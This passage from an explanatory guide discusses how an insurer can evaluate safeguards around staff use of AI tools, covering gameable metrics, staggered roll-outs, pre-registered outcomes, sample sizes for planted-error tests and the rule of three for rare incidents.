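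Someone who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask or write down. To check whether AI-written summaries are accurate, the insurer's reviewers have to read the original complaints too.

### What to measure

No single number will do, because each one misses something and people can improve it without reducing harm.

| Measure | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
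| Share of uses that keep the default | Staff who have stopped using the tool, and protections that don't work | Hide the switch, or leave the heaviest users out of the count |
| Overrides, with reasons | Bad decisions that needed no override | Pick the first reason on the list, or discourage justified overrides |
| Time taken on the safe route | What staff need to know, and tasks the route can't do | Start the clock after the wait, or approve without reading |
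| Movement to unapproved tools | Use on personal phones and home computers | Block the sites that the network can see, so the use moves elsewhere |
| Planted errors caught | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Plant easy ones, or warn colleagues |
| Actual incidents | Leaks that nobody noticed or reported | Define "incident" narrowly, or make reporting unpleasant |

Counting overrides doesn't show whether they were justified. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The insurer could have someone check 20 overrides a month against the files.

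A fall in alerts is also ambiguous. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of visits with a serious first alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the alert from appearing.

Planting errors comes closest to measuring whether a human check works. The insurer should use invented customers, so that a missed error doesn't leak real customers' data. Similarly, when Anthropic planted dangerous commands, it changed only the displayed text. The insurer can base new tests on last quarter's real mistakes. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and the insurer should use the results to judge the design, not individual employees, because people who fear for their jobs will warn each other about the tests.

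The insurer can find unreported incidents by comparing a random sample of sent letters with the customers' files. In the earlier example, 50 of 20,000 letters a month contained details about the wrong customer, so a sample of 2,000 would include about five such letters. At two minutes a letter, checking all 2,000 would take about 67 hours. That is too much work to do every month, but the insurer may be able to do it twice a year.

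### How to test a change

Comparing the months before and after a change can mislead, because something else may have changed at the same time. England's switch to opt-out organ donation coincided with the start of the COVID pandemic, which complicated the evaluation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*.

A staggered roll-out avoids much of this problem. Suppose the insurer has 20 teams and draws lots to decide which five get the new setting each quarter. In the second quarter, ten teams have it and ten don't, and a rush of storm claims would affect both groups. Every team eventually gets the setting, so managers have less reason to object. The palliative care trial worked this way, with hospitals switching in turn.

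Randomising whole teams makes sense when colleagues pass on habits and workarounds. Agweyu and colleagues similarly randomised clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who has learned something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. The insurer should also analyse every employee in their original group, even if they have stopped using the tool. Otherwise the results would leave out people who stopped because they disliked the new setting.

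Before starting, the insurer should write down one main outcome, such as the number of letters per 1,000 that contain another customer's details, whichever tool the employee used. If it waits and picks the best of ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will show a "significant" difference even if the change did nothing. Evaluation plans sometimes have to change, as when a software error meant that the physicians in Abaluck and colleagues' study at first always saw the unassisted plan before the assisted one. When the researchers discovered the error, they publicly registered that they would use only later patients for those ratings.

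The test also has to last long enough to show whether the effect changes over time. The Kenyan tool's effect grew after the clinics began actively encouraging staff to use it, whereas the effect on pension savings shrank over several years. An AI tool may change too often for a five-year study, but the insurer could measure the outcome after one, six and twelve months, and again after a major update. It would need to have a few low-risk teams wait the full year before switching, because once every team has switched there is no comparison group.

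### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether asking staff a question about the file helps them notice errors in AI-written summaries. It randomly assigns employees to see the question or not, and plants errors in both groups. The number of tests it needs is roughly:

*Tests per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ is the share of errors that people catch without the question, and p₂ is the share they catch with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

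| Caught without the question | Caught with the question | Tests per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 60% | 70% | 353 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,467 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many tests. The formula also treats every test as independent, but a careful employee will tend to catch all of theirs. The usual correction multiplies the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of tests per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With three tests each and a correlation of 0.2, the 353 tests in each group become 495, which requires 165 employees per group. An insurer with 400 employees could just about manage that, but it couldn't detect a five-point improvement, which at the same correlation would take at least 294 employees per group, however many tests each person took.

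### What a year without incidents proves

Real incidents are much rarer than planted ones, and a long run without any is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If each use has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after *n* uses without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*.

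If staff use the tool 10,000 times in a month and the insurer finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 36 leaks a year. After a year and 120,000 uses with no leaks found, the upper limit falls to 1 in 40,000. Both limits hold only if the insurer would have noticed every leak. If it notices only one in five, the limit after a year is five times as high, or 1 in 8,000.

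For disasters, waiting for enough data takes too long. To show that the database leaks in fewer than 1 in 100,000 unprotected uses, the insurer would need 300,000 such uses without a leak. The earlier example had 6,000 unprotected uses a year (5% of all uses), so this would take 50 years. The tool would have changed many times by then, and a single bad update can cause a thousand leaks at once. For harms like this, the insurer has to test the protections directly, for example by trying to export an invented customer database.

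### When a good dashboard hides a failed design

The insurer can detect some failures only by comparing two numbers. If staff keep masking on in 95% of uses but total use of the approved tool has fallen by a third, they are probably doing the missing work elsewhere. If they catch nearly all the planted errors but the random sample of letters is no better than before, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

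Other signs that a safeguard may not be working appear in the detailed records. Reviewers who used to take a minute may now approve everything in two seconds. Overrides may fall to almost nothing in the week after a manager complains about them, or forty requests may give the same reason in the same words. A temporary exception to masking that has been renewed six times has become that team's default, even though the main chart still shows masking as the default for everyone.

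It also matters who discovers the leaks. If customers report most of them by phone and nobody has pressed the tool's report button in six months, the low number on the incident chart mainly shows that staff aren't reporting.
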